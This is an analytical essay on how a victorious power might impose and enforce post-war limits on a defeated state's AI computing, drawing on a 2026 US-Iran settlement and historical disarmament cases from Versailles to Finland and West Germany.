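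The United States and Iran reached a ceasefire on 8 April, and five days later the United States began blockading Iran's ports. In June the two countries agreed a 14-point memorandum, and President Trump signed a paper copy at the Palace of Versailles, as Financial Express' *Inside the US-Iran MoU* (2026) reported.

None of the memorandum's 14 points covers AI, chips or computing, according to the text Treene, Liptak and Salem published in *US releases official agreement with Iran*. American officials told them that Iran had also made private commitments, but mentioned only nuclear ones. Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons and agreed at least to dilute its enriched uranium under international supervision. Iranian media reported that missiles were off the agenda, though AFP's *What we know about Iran-US deal to end war* (2026) treated that as unclear. A bomb had wrecked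 Iran's main AI centre two months earlier, yet the United States apparently asked for no limit on rebuilding it. The memorandum could even have helped Iran rebuild, because it included a plan for at least $300 billion of reconstruction money and a schedule for ending sanctions.

Because the two sides did not trust each other, the negotiators divided the bargain into steps. The United States would lift its blockade in proportion to the shipping that Iran let through the Strait of Hormuz, and would allow oil sales and release frozen funds. Talks on the harder questions would then run for 60 days. An American official called this a dial that Washington could turn up as Iran's behaviour improved. Small steps are a sensible answer to the commitment problem because a state that takes one loses little if the other side cheats, but they also give both sides many occasions to accuse each other of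 cheating.

The bargain failed within weeks. Iran had promised free passage for only 60 days, and Iranian media said it would charge fees afterwards. By late June the two sides already had to agree to halt tit-for-tat attacks, according to RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*. On 13 July Trump announced that the blockade would resume (Datoc, 2026, *Trump returns to war with Iran from 'position of strength'*). The deadline for a final deal passed on 17 August. By then, American strategy centred on open-ended economic pressure, according to Scribner (2026), *Trump's evolving endgame for the Iran war, in 6 quotes*.

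Domestic politics also affected the timing. In October Trump suspended strikes until after the midterm elections but kept the blockade, according to the Russian news outlet 360. The Russian magazine Expert reports that the two sides still exchanged limited strikes throughout October and November.

The dispute is now largely about who moves first. Qatar has proposed a two-day exchange (Croucher, *Trump says no Iran deal*, 2026). The United States would lift the blockade and release some frozen funds while Iran admitted UN inspectors to its bombed nuclear sites, and the strait would reopen on the second day. But Trump said at the start of December that he was not seeking any agreement, and Iran refuses to discuss its nuclear programme until the war and the blockade end (India TV, *Trump rules out deal with Iran*). On 5 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that the June memorandum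 could still serve as a basis for talks (Xinhua, *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness*, 2026).

The blockade has hurt Iran's economy badly, but it resembles the Ruhr occupation more than the London Ultimatum because Iran has no clear way to end it by complying. No inspectors are in the country, so nobody outside can check what Iran is doing. In late November Israel's defence minister said, without giving details, that Iran was developing chemical weapons, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). Iran called the claim propaganda. Governments argued over Iraq in much the same way before the 2003 war.

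### How fast a victor would have to be

A large training run takes weeks or months, and the Allies' general inspection of Germany took five months. A state could therefore start a run after the inspectors' first visit and finish it long before their last. Combined with the earlier formula for hidden clusters, the timing rule gives the number of chips that would beat any given response:

chips = limit in FLOP ÷ (response time in days × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds)

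The response time is the time the victor needs to detect a violation, decide what to do and act. A hidden cluster with more H100s than the table shows would finish training before the victor could stop it.

| Response time | Limit of 10^24 FLOP | Limit of 10^25 FLOP | Limit of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 4,100 | 41,000 | 4.1 million |
| 46 days (Iraq, from the end of all cooperation to the bombing) | 630 | 6,300 | 630,000 |
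| Five months (Germany's general inspection) | 190 | 1,900 | 190,000 |

At the strictest limit, even a one-week response would be too slow to stop a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which would draw about 7 megawatts, too little for satellites to detect reliably. At a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the victor could take five months to respond and still stop any cluster smaller than 190,000 chips, and a cluster of that size or larger would be hard to hide. A victor that expects to respond slowly, perhaps because it has to consult allies, should therefore choose a high limit.

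Responding late to a violation also matters more with AI than it did with Iraq's weapons. UN inspectors could destroy a nerve agent years after Iraq had made it. A finished model is much harder to eliminate, because the state can hide copies of its weights.

The decision is the easiest of the three steps to shorten, because the victor can make it in advance. At a monitored data centre, inspectors could have standing orders to cut the power as soon as their instruments detected an unapproved run, and argue about it afterwards. They would sometimes shut down a hospital's computers by mistake, but the power could be restored the same day, so this would be far less dangerous than a mistaken air strike.

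AI chips could enforce some of the limits themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests updating the chips' basic software so that they can estimate their location from signal delays and disable themselves if they have been tampered with or moved to a forbidden country. The estimate would be accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, so it would help against smuggling across borders but not against moving chips between buildings in one city. A victor could also require each chip to obtain a new licence every week. If the victor stopped issuing licences, the chips would stop working within a week. This would not affect older chips that the state had hidden and never updated, and a determined state would try to bypass the licence check on the others.

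### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Center for AI Safety head Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI, also propose a way for great powers to restrain each other without either having won a war. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It is the threat of sabotage behind the model of American and Chinese strikes on AI hardware. Rivals would carry out the threat because they could not risk being dominated by a state with superintelligence or by an AI that nobody controlled. Each state knows this, so none makes a bid for dominance. They think this already describes relations between the leading powers, though it would need careful maintenance.

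The attackers would escalate in stages, beginning by spying on the developers. They might then interfere secretly, for instance by corrupting a training run or making its chips fail more often. After that, they would move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power stations, then to physical attacks on those sites. The most serious step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect cyberattacks to be enough in most cases. They doubt that anyone could escape by building underground, because construction would take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage the site before it opened.

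Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state has to act before its rival's project succeeds. The whole scheme therefore depends on the rule for when to act.

The main objection is that rivals may not see enough of each other's progress in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, since DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that depended heavily on better methods. A breakthrough could also happen too fast for spies to notice, or in any of a dozen laboratories. A government that missed it could let its rival become dominant, while one that mistook an ordinary cloud-computing project for a race to superintelligence could start a needless war. Each side might also attack early because it expected the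 other to.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer a partial answer, that a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They suggest that an AI system could inspect a rival's data centre and report only whether the rival was breaking the rules, so neither side would learn the other's secrets. Nobody has such a system that both governments would trust, so the proposal does not yet help much.

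Escalation is the other worry. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that China might fear American retaliation too much to attack, especially if the United States had promised to hit back. There is also no obvious moment to attack, because a country can enlarge its training runs a little at a time. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter, and that small attacks would show where the limits lay before anyone reached for missiles. He puts the chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power to American superintelligence at 70 per cent. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it attacks, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down:

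0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

Delaney therefore thinks there is about a one in four chance that this kind of deterrence slows AI development by at least six months. He multiplies three probability estimates as if they were largely independent, although he admits that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight back. The figure is a personal guess, but it shows how a plan can be unlikely to work even when each step is plausible.

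*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a race for superintelligence and concludes that such a race creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because of commitment problems. Delaney similarly argues that the United States could promise never to use superintelligence against China, but nothing would make it keep that promise once it was strong enough to ignore everyone else.

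### When only one side can carry out the threat

After a defeat, MAIM would be mostly one-sided. The United States has to worry about how China would respond to a cyberattack, but a victor could sabotage a defeated state's data centres with much less fear of reprisal. It might also have inspectors inside them, so it would depend less on spies. The defeated state's sympathisers could still attack the victor, but they would be unlikely to stop a great power's AI programme.

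Iran shows that a state can still hit back despite heavy bombing and blockade. Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026) reports that in October the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, threatened to attack these targets in the region if the war escalated again. He later told CNN that this would cause a worse economic crisis than 1929. Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* gives reasons to doubt this, since the Gulf states can intercept many missiles and American AI companies have most of their capacity elsewhere. Rezaei was clearly exaggerating, but the threat is not empty, because Iranian drones have already put Amazon data centres out of action for months.

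A victor that fears no reprisal also has less reason to keep its own promises. That could make the limits it imposes harder to enforce, because a defeated state that expects punishment whatever it does has little reason to comply. The victor could reassure the defeated state somewhat by letting outsiders decide when that state had complied, or by placing money with a neutral bank that would pay it out on fixed dates. Under the June memorandum, a binding Security Council resolution would have endorsed the final deal. But the United States and Britain went to war with Iraq in 2003 without the Council's agreement.

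Punishments also have to fit the violation, or the defeated state will not believe the victor would carry them out. A government is unlikely to restart a war over 100 missing chips, and a state tempted to hide them would probably realise this. Controls on computing allow smaller punishments than bombing. The victor could shut down a declared data centre for a month, cancel the next delivery of chips or cut off access to rented computers abroad. It could impose any of these quickly and lift them when the state complied. But they would also hurt ordinary firms and hospitals, so the victor would face pressure to stop.

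### A loser with nuclear weapons

If a state lost a conventional war but kept its nuclear weapons, the victor could hardly bomb its data centres or force inspectors on it without risking nuclear retaliation. Fearon doubts that even a large lead in AI would change this, and Delaney adds that a government can protect its launch systems from hackers by keeping them off any network. An attack that missed some launchers could leave dozens of warheads ready to fire. A victor might accept that risk if it believed its own survival was at stake, but it would be reckless to accept it to enforce a limit on chips.

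North Korea is the closest example, although no country has defeated it since it acquired nuclear weapons. It expelled international inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested its first nuclear device in 2006. Other governments have responded mainly with sanctions, which have not stopped it from building more weapons.

A victor would have to act against such a state from outside, for example by keeping chips out and refusing to rent it computing power. It might also try secret sabotage. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have created Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010. Iran had no bomb then, but cyberattacks between nuclear powers are already common, and none has led to a nuclear war. Such an attack may achieve little, though, as Iran had replaced the damaged centrifuges within about a year.

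A victor would therefore have to deal with nuclear weapons before AI. Before the attacks of June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. If a defeated state could turn such a stock into several bombs before the victor responded, it could probably defy limits on its computing as well. This may be why the United States bargained over uranium in June and left out computing, though Iran's AI capacity was also too small to cause alarm.

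## How post-war limits end

Victors have usually abandoned their limits before the loser was strong enough to defy them. Some disagreed about what the limits were for, and others wanted the loser's help against a new enemy. In 1992, Johan Molander, who wrote the chapter on Iraq in the volume Tanner edited, identified deciding when to stop as a weak point of armament control, especially when it involves long-term monitoring. The Allies had already faced this problem with Germany.

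### Locarno and the departure of the inspectors

The Allies never agreed on why they were disarming Germany. Lloyd George had campaigned on abolishing Britain's conscript army, and a disarmed Germany would let him bring the troops home. President Wilson wanted to punish Germany for a time and then admit it to the League of Nations as an equal. The French expected Germany to seek revenge under any government, and their prime minister, Georges Clemenceau, refused to sign a treaty whose limits would expire. But the American delegates knew that the Senate would not agree to keep officers in Germany indefinitely.

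The compromise made the limits permanent, but the inspectors would leave once Germany had disarmed. After that, the League's Council could order an investigation by majority vote if it suspected cheating.

By 1925 the inspectors had a list of German violations, but the Allies had little wish to argue about them. France had found in the Ruhr that using force was expensive, and Britain had held a veto in the control commission since 1923. The Locarno treaties, signed that December, gave the Allies a way to avoid the dispute. Germany accepted its borders with France and Belgium and promised to keep the Rhineland demilitarised. Britain and Italy promised to help whichever side came under attack. In return, the Allies began to treat Germany as a partner. They withdrew their troops from the Cologne area that winter, and the League admitted Germany in September 1926. The inspectors left at the end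 of January 1927. J. H. Morgan, a British officer who had served with them, claimed that the Allies had given up the inspections in exchange for Locarno.

The Allies knew that Germany was still cheating. In December 1926, German Social Democrats leaked details of the army's secret work in the Soviet Union to the Manchester Guardian. A speaker then repeated the charges in the German parliament and the Soviets confirmed them, but the Allies took no action. Tanner argues that they held back because they had come to fear a German alliance with the Soviet Union more than German violations.

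The arrangements for the years after the inspectors left achieved very little. A few military experts stayed in Germany until 1930, with no right to inspect anything, and the League's Council never ordered an investigation. It was also hard to answer Germany's argument that its disarmament under the treaty was meant to let all nations begin limiting their arms, and that the others had not done so. A general disarmament conference finally met in 1932, and that December the western powers accepted in principle that Germany should have equal rights.

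Hitler withdrew Germany from the World Disarmament Conference and the League of Nations in October 1933. In March 1935 he brought back conscription and announced an army of 36 divisions, when the Treaty of Versailles allowed ten. Three months later Britain signed an agreement, without consulting France, that let Germany build a navy 35 per cent as large as its own. In March 1936 German troops marched into the Rhineland, which broke both the Versailles and Locarno treaties. France and Britain protested but took no further action.

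The Allies had eight years between the inspectors' departure and Hitler's open repudiation of the limits in which to change their minds. A victor that withdrew its AI inspectors might have only months, because a state with a few hundred undeclared H100s could train a model past a limit of 10^24 FLOP well within a year. As with the Allies, the victor might be tempted to withdraw them because a rival was courting the loser. If China offered a defeated state chips and closer ties, the victor would have to decide whether strict inspections were worth pushing that state into an alliance with China.

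### Italy's four years

The Cold War made some limits obsolete almost as soon as they took effect. Italy's 1947 peace treaty capped its army at 185,000 soldiers and 65,000 military police, limited it to 200 medium and heavy tanks, and forbade bombers. In June 1948 the American embassy in Rome found Italy in breach of 20 of the 27 military articles, with 463 tanks, though not all of them worked, according to Leopoldo Nuti's chapter in UNIDIR's *From Versailles to Baghdad*. The embassy advised against acting on the violations because they made Italy better able to resist an attack or an uprising.

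By 1951 the United States was pressing a reluctant Italian government to spend more on weapons, though Italy's peace treaty still limited how many it could have. In September Japan received a much more generous peace treaty, and Italy, which had changed sides in 1943 and fought alongside the Allies, resented the difference. At the end of the year the United States, Britain and France declared the Italian treaty's military clauses inconsistent with Italy's new position. In 1952 Italy told the Soviet Union that its treaty obligations to that country were void too.

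The Soviet Union treated its own former enemies in much the same way. Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria signed similar treaties in 1947. Mihály Fülöp argues in the same volume that the three countries flagrantly broke the treaties because Moscow was preparing for war with Yugoslavia.

### West Germany rearms inside an alliance

West Germany was a harder case, because its neighbours wanted it to contribute soldiers but still feared a German army. In 1951 the western powers' Intergovernmental Study Group on Germany told occupation officials to keep refusing most arms production, but to review the arrangements as soon as Germany agreed to contribute to western defence. The French first proposed an integrated European army, in which German units would serve under a common command. In 1952 six countries signed a treaty to create it, but the French parliament rejected the treaty in August 1954.

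The replacement took two months to negotiate. In October 1954 West Germany and Italy joined a defensive alliance that Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had formed in 1948, partly to guard against a German revival. The members renamed it the Western European Union. The amended treaty took effect on 6 May 1955, according to *Modified Brussels Treaty (Paris, 23 October 1954)* (2003), a page from CVCE, a research centre on European integration. West Germany joined NATO at the same time.

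West Germany's arms limits were in Protocol III of that treaty, which recorded Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's promise that the country would not manufacture certain weapons on its territory. The first group was atomic, biological and chemical weapons. The second included long-range and guided missiles, strategic bombers, all but small warships, and influence mines, which detect a passing ship without touching it. West Germany also accepted supervision by an agency of the alliance.

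The western allies could relax the limits on the second group without renegotiating the treaty. According to the text in the GHDI document collection, West Germany had to ask for the change, NATO's supreme commander had to say that the armed forces needed it, and two-thirds of the alliance's Council had to agree. The first group had no such procedure. In May 1961 the Council let West Germany build eight destroyers of up to 6,000 tons and dropped the ban on influence mines (Hansard 1961). It amended the warship limits five times between 1958 and 1973 (Hansard 1980) and abolished them in 1980. The remaining limits on conventional weapons ended in 1986. The ban on atomic, biological and chemical weapons is still in force because Germany repeated the promise when it reunified in 1990. Germany also agreed that year to keep its forces below 370,000.

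This arrangement lasted about twice as long as the military clauses of Versailles, and West Germany largely kept to it. One reason is that the limits did not leave it defenceless. In Tanner's account, German leaders turned to illegal rearmament in the 1920s because they felt permanently exposed to attack. After 1955, the countries that limited West Germany's weapons were also bound to defend it, and Britain promised to keep four divisions and an air force on the continent. The other members also let the agency check the weapons they held on the mainland of Europe. Dankward Gerhold, who wrote the volume's chapter on Protocol III, calls it the first alliance treaty to include arms control among the partners.

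The comparison gives the Western European Union too much credit, though. West Germany was part of a divided country, with several hundred thousand allied troops on its soil and the Soviet army across the border. It had good reason to accept almost any terms that kept the Americans there. A future victor could copy the voting rules but might not share an enemy with the defeated state.

Protocol III restricted what West Germany could make much more than what it could buy or host. German forces trained to use American nuclear weapons that stayed in American custody, so West Germany was part of a nuclear alliance without having its own bomb. This approach would transfer well to AI. A victor could forbid a state to train large models but still let its hospitals, firms and even its army use an ally's models on computers the ally controlled.

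### Japan, Finland and Austria

In 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, proposed that the four main victors keep Japan disarmed for 25 years. But the peace treaty that Japan signed in September 1951 set no limits on its forces and recognised its right to defend itself. By then the United States was fighting in Korea from bases in Japan.

Japan's 1947 constitution already contained a stricter rule than most victors would have demanded. Article 9 renounces war and bars Japan from ever maintaining land, sea or air forces. American officers drafted the constitution in about a week, but the Japanese parliament amended and passed it. Takako Ueta's chapter in the UNIDIR volume argues that such self-imposed limits can replace limits imposed by a victor, provided the country writes them into its constitution.

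The American government soon regretted Article 9 of Japan's constitution. In July 1950 General MacArthur, who ran the occupation, ordered Japan to create a "police reserve" of 75,000 men, which grew into today's Self-Defence Forces. American negotiators wanted a much larger army, but the prime minister, Shigeru Yoshida, cited the constitution in refusing and spent the money on recovery. In 1953 the American vice-president, Richard Nixon, said in Tokyo that disarming Japan had been a mistake. Japanese voters had come to value Article 9, so for decades their governments reinterpreted it instead of amending it. From 1976 they also tried to keep military spending below 1 per cent of national income, a limit that no foreign power had asked for.

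Japan could keep this limit because the United States protected it. The two countries signed a security treaty on the same day as the peace treaty, and a revised version in 1960 committed the United States to act if anyone attacked Japan. The limit lasted because Japan wanted to keep it and had American protection in place of the forces it gave up.

**Finland's trained reserve.** Finland had fought the Soviet Union alongside Germany, and its 1947 peace treaty allowed it 41,900 men under arms and 60 aircraft. The treaty also banned submarines, guided missiles and German equipment. Britain thought the limit on men covered everyone with military training, while the Soviet Union took a looser view. Finland decided that it covered only the men serving at any one time. Conscripts trained for some months and went home, so Finland built up a trained reserve of over a million. It planned to call up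 530,000 of them in a war, nearly 13 times the treaty limit. It also kept enough surplus weapons from the war to equip 15 divisions.

The missile ban was more awkward. In the early 1960s Finnish diplomats argued that the 1947 treaty was meant to ban long-range rockets like the German V-2, not short-range defensive missiles. Britain agreed in October 1962, on condition that Finland bought about as many missiles from Britain as from the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union then wanted to be the only supplier of surface-to-air missiles. Finland bought none of those, but it did buy Soviet missiles for its fighters and British anti-tank missiles, all without any change to the treaty's text.

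On 21 September 1990, nine days after the treaty that restored full German sovereignty, Finland declared its military limits void, apart from the ban on nuclear weapons. It had told Britain and the Soviet Union of the decision a few days earlier, without asking their permission. The commander of the Finnish forces said the limits had not seriously hampered them. In a chapter on Finland, Pauli Järvenpää says he thinks lack of money held back Finnish defence more than the limits did.

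A limit on chips would have the same gap as the Finnish limit on soldiers. It would restrict how much hardware a state could run at once, but trained models remain after the chips are put to other uses. A state could train one permitted model after another and accumulate a large collection, much as Finland accumulated reservists.

The State Treaty of 1955 ended the four main victors' occupation of Austria and imposed military limits, including a ban on guided missiles. In his chapter on Austria, Heinz Vetschera describes a campaign against the missile ban that began in 1964 and made real progress only in the 1980s. Much of the argument was among Austrians, over what the treaty allowed. In November 1990, Austria followed Finland in declaring its military limits obsolete.

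| State | Limits in force | How they ended |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1920–1935 | The Allies withdrew inspectors in 1927, and Hitler repudiated the limits |
| Italy | 1947–1951 | The western victors dropped them to let Italy rearm |
| Finland | 1947–1990 | Finland declared them void, except the nuclear ban |
| West Germany | 1955–1986 | Its allies removed them in stages, except on atomic, biological and chemical weapons |
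| Austria | 1955–1990 | Austria declared them obsolete |
| Japan | None by treaty | Japan kept its constitutional limits and reinterpreted them |

The longest-lasting limits were ones that somebody could loosen without abolishing them. West Germany had a formal procedure for this, while Finland relied on two victors who disagreed with each other and both wanted to sell it weapons. This flexibility probably helped the limits last, but the Cold War also kept many other European arrangements in place, and the limits on Finland and Austria ended within months of the Cold War's end.

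### Was Versailles too harsh or too weak?

People who want to limit AI and people who think such limits are hopeless both argue over the lessons of Versailles. On one view, the treaty failed because it humiliated Germany. Tanner argues that the sight of foreign officers with a right to go anywhere left Germans deeply resentful, and that in the long run this resentment outweighed any security the disarmament had brought. In 1933, the German general Wilhelm Groener made a narrower version of this argument, that abolishing conscription had driven young men into extremist militias, including the Nazis'.

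Others blame the Allies for failing to enforce the treaty. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the Allies knew about the German violations and that Germany kept cheating because it faced no serious consequences. They cite the British disarmament campaigner Philip Noel-Baker, who blamed a lack of political will.

The 1945 settlement counts against the first view. It was far harsher than Versailles. Germany lost about a quarter of its pre-war territory, the victors divided and governed the rest, and millions of Germans in the east lost their homes. Yet no German government has tried to reverse the settlement by force. The case doesn't show that harshness alone works either, because within a few years the western powers stopped treating West Germany as an enemy, raised the limits on its industry and gave it Marshall Plan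 aid.

The Ruhr occupation is hard to reconcile with the second view. It was the most forceful attempt to enforce the treaty, and the Allies lost almost two years of weapons inspections because of it. The London Ultimatum, which threatened action that Germany could avoid by complying, had worked much better.

The French writer Jacques Bainville argued in 1920 that the peace was too gentle for what was harsh in it, which still seems about right. The Treaty of Versailles gave Germany strong reasons to want revenge and left it with most of the population and industry it would need. Tanner blames the other powers' failure to disarm more than the fact that the Allies dictated the terms. If he is right, a victor that kept expanding its own AI without limit could expect the loser to complain of the same unequal treatment.

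Quackenbush and Venteicher (2008), in *Settlements, Outcomes, and the Recurrence of Conflict*, studied how long peace lasted after 2,973 disputes between pairs of states from 1816 to 2001. They counted a dispute whenever one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. Peace lasted longest when one side imposed a settlement, compared with when the two sides negotiated one or reached none. Once they accounted for the type of settlement, the outcome of the dispute, such as a victory or a stalemate, made no significant difference.

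Their method, survival analysis, estimates how each factor changes the risk that peace will break down in a given year. Small differences in that risk add up. If an imposed settlement cut the yearly risk of a new dispute from 5 per cent to 3 per cent, say, the chance of 20 peaceful years would rise:

0.95^20 ≈ 36 per cent, but 0.97^20 ≈ 54 per cent

*Ensuring Peace*, by Nigel Lo, Barry Hashimoto and Dan Reiter, was published the same year and found that peace after wars between 1914 and 2001 lasted longer when a foreign power had replaced the loser's government. Germany and Japan after 1945 fit this pattern. In 1918, by contrast, the Germans overthrew the Kaiser themselves, and the Allies had to deal with the government that replaced him.

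These findings count against the idea that imposed terms are bound to fail. They are weaker evidence about Versailles than they look, because most of the disputes were small, many involving a few shots or some ships at sea. States that can impose terms are also usually much stronger than their opponents, and that strength, rather than the terms, may keep the peace. Alexander Downes and Lindsey O'Rourke later complicated the result on regime change, arguing in 2016 that it seldom improves relations because an imposed leader has to please both the foreign power and the people at home.

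*Not All Peace Years Are Created Equal* (Peterson and Quackenbush 2010) found that trade between former enemies helped keep the peace after an imposed settlement, but not clearly after a negotiated one. This fits West Germany and Japan, which both became large trading partners of the countries that had defeated them. An embargo on everything connected with AI would cut off some of the trade between a defeated state and the victors.

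None of these studies measured whether the loser obeyed limits on its weapons. Peace can last without strict compliance, as it did for decades between Finland and the Soviet Union while Finland interpreted its treaty as loosely as it dared. The studies are therefore some evidence about whether a victor will have to fight again, but very little about whether the loser will stay under a compute ceiling.

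### Terms a loser might accept

The arrangements that lasted after 1945 gave the defeated state something in exchange for its weapons. A settlement on AI could do the same by offering access to computing, a share of AI's benefits, protection and an eventual end to the limits. Nobody has negotiated such a settlement, so the argument for one rests on proposals and inferences from history.

The defeated state could keep most of its chips in another country and use them over the internet. If inspectors found a secret cluster at home, the host could switch the chips off. The penalty would be large but would not physically hurt anyone, and the host could reverse it the next day.

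The idea also works in the other direction. *Demonstrating Restraint* proposes that the United States could reassure its rivals by housing many of its own chips in a country it does not control. It would use them remotely as usual, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke a promise not to threaten a rival's survival. A victor could make the same kind of deposit to persuade a defeated state that it would not attack again. The deposit would have to satisfy this condition:

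value of the deposit × chance that the host can destroy it in time > gain from breaking the promise

Suppose that attacking again would be worth 20 to the victor, and that the host had an even chance of destroying the chips before the victor's forces retook them. The deposit would have to be worth more than 40 to deter an attack. According to the paper, the right amount is hard to set, because a country with very powerful AI might become so rich that today's largest plausible deposit would look trivial. One suggestion is to pledge things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical objects.

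Finding a neutral host would also be difficult. American export rules limit which customers foreign data centres can serve with American chips, so a host that relied on those chips would not be independent of an American victor. A host that used Chinese chips might be too close to Beijing for the victor to accept.

In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, which replaced an Allied body that had controlled the Ruhr's output. France and West Germany each gained a permanent say over the other's steel. A defeated state would find a joint authority over data centres easier to accept than foreign inspectors. But France was willing to submit its own steelworks to the authority, and it is hard to imagine a leading AI power doing that with its largest data centres for the sake of a country it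 had just beaten.

**Shared benefits.** *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that a leading power could use its AI on problems such as disease, so that rivals also benefit from its progress. The victor could offer a defeated state something more specific, such as cheap access to models for medicine and schools, or a computing quota that grew each year it complied. The Marshall Plan is the obvious precedent, and it also benefited the Americans because recipients spent much of the money on American goods. An AI version could likewise make the loser dependent on the victor's companies. The victor could then threaten to cut off the service, but this dependence would also give the loser a reason to develop its own models in secret.

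**Guarantees.** Before it disarms, a defeated state will want assurance that the victor will not make new demands afterwards. Promises are weakest when one side is about to become much more powerful. *Demonstrating Restraint* explains why a leading power cannot prove its good faith by spending a lot of money up front or committing itself to regular spending in future. A government that meant to betray the promise would spend the money just as readily, because it would have even more to gain from avoiding an attack in the meantime. A better signal would hurt the government only if it broke its word. Public promises work this way, but they are weak here because voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a former enemy, and a sufficiently dominant country might not care about its reputation abroad.

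Intentions can also change, and a promise from one president may mean little under the next, as Iran found when the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018. The paper suggests measures to make a sudden attack harder, such as requiring the president to consult Congress first. It also suggests writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. That would be a useful signal but a poor guarantee, because developers cannot yet make models follow such rules reliably, anyone with the weights can undo the training at little expense, and the other side would have no good way to check whether the models comply.

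The paper concludes that restraint is hard to make credible when everyone is certain that one country will dominate, and more feasible when rivals are unsure whether dominance is possible or whether the leader wants it. A state that has just lost a war has much less of this uncertainty, so it would probably need more than the victor's word. West Germany and Japan had American troops on their territory who would have been in danger from the first day of any attack, but those troops protected them from the Soviet Union. A loser that fears the victor itself would need a guarantee from a third power strong enough to deter the victor, which the victor would see as an enemy alliance.

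**An end date.** The limits of 1919 were permanent, so Germany had no prospect of ending them by complying. The 2015 agreement with Iran instead restricted the number of centrifuges for about ten years and the level of enrichment for fifteen. Critics in Washington complained that Iran could simply wait for the restrictions to expire. They had a point, but every limit in the table above except Japan's also ended, or lost most of its content, within 45 years.

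AI limits would weaken on their own even without an end date, because better methods let a state do more with the same chips. Suppose a settlement began with the strict ceiling of 80 H100s and let the number double every year as a reward for good behaviour. If algorithmic efficiency also tripled every year, the state's effective compute after four years would have grown by:

2^4 × 3^4 = 16 × 81 ≈ 1,300 times

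The extra chips would account for only a small part of the growth, so the victor could be fairly generous with them, or could set a lower initial limit and promise to raise it faster. Either way, the limits would delay the defeated state by a few years. That delay might matter a good deal to a victor who feared a race to superintelligence in that period. It would matter much less to one who feared guided drones, which the defeated state could learn to make from published work.

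**Would the loser cheat?** Dodge and Hochberg think so, and they would reject a settlement like this. Their article is about China, which they expect to sign an AI agreement and break it, as Germany did with Versailles. In their view, American courts and companies would obey the rules while the Chinese Communist Party ignored them, so an agreement would slow only the United States. They also argue that inspectors cannot count AI as they count missiles, because the same model can draft a legal brief and, hours later, a cyberattack. They acknowledge that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the part of the article that makes this second argument.

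The comparison with Germany is weaker than it seems. Versailles limited only the losers, and Britain and France could have enforced its terms against Germany's army of 100,000 men at any time before 1933. An AI settlement after a decisive victory would also limit only the losers and leave the victors able to enforce it. Not every defeated state cheated, either. West Germany kept the important parts of its agreement for 31 years, and Finland stretched every clause it could but never tried to build a nuclear weapon.

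Dodge and Hochberg's argument about political will is stronger. Any settlement with inspections and rewards will need governments that are prepared to withdraw the rewards, and the Allies had lost interest by 1927. Dodge and Hochberg propose keeping chips, chip-making tools and expertise away from adversaries for as long as possible instead of seeking agreements. They cite estimates that the American advantage in these supplies has a half-life of five to ten years, similar to the little over seven years that inspectors stayed in Germany, and think good policy could achieve the longer figure.
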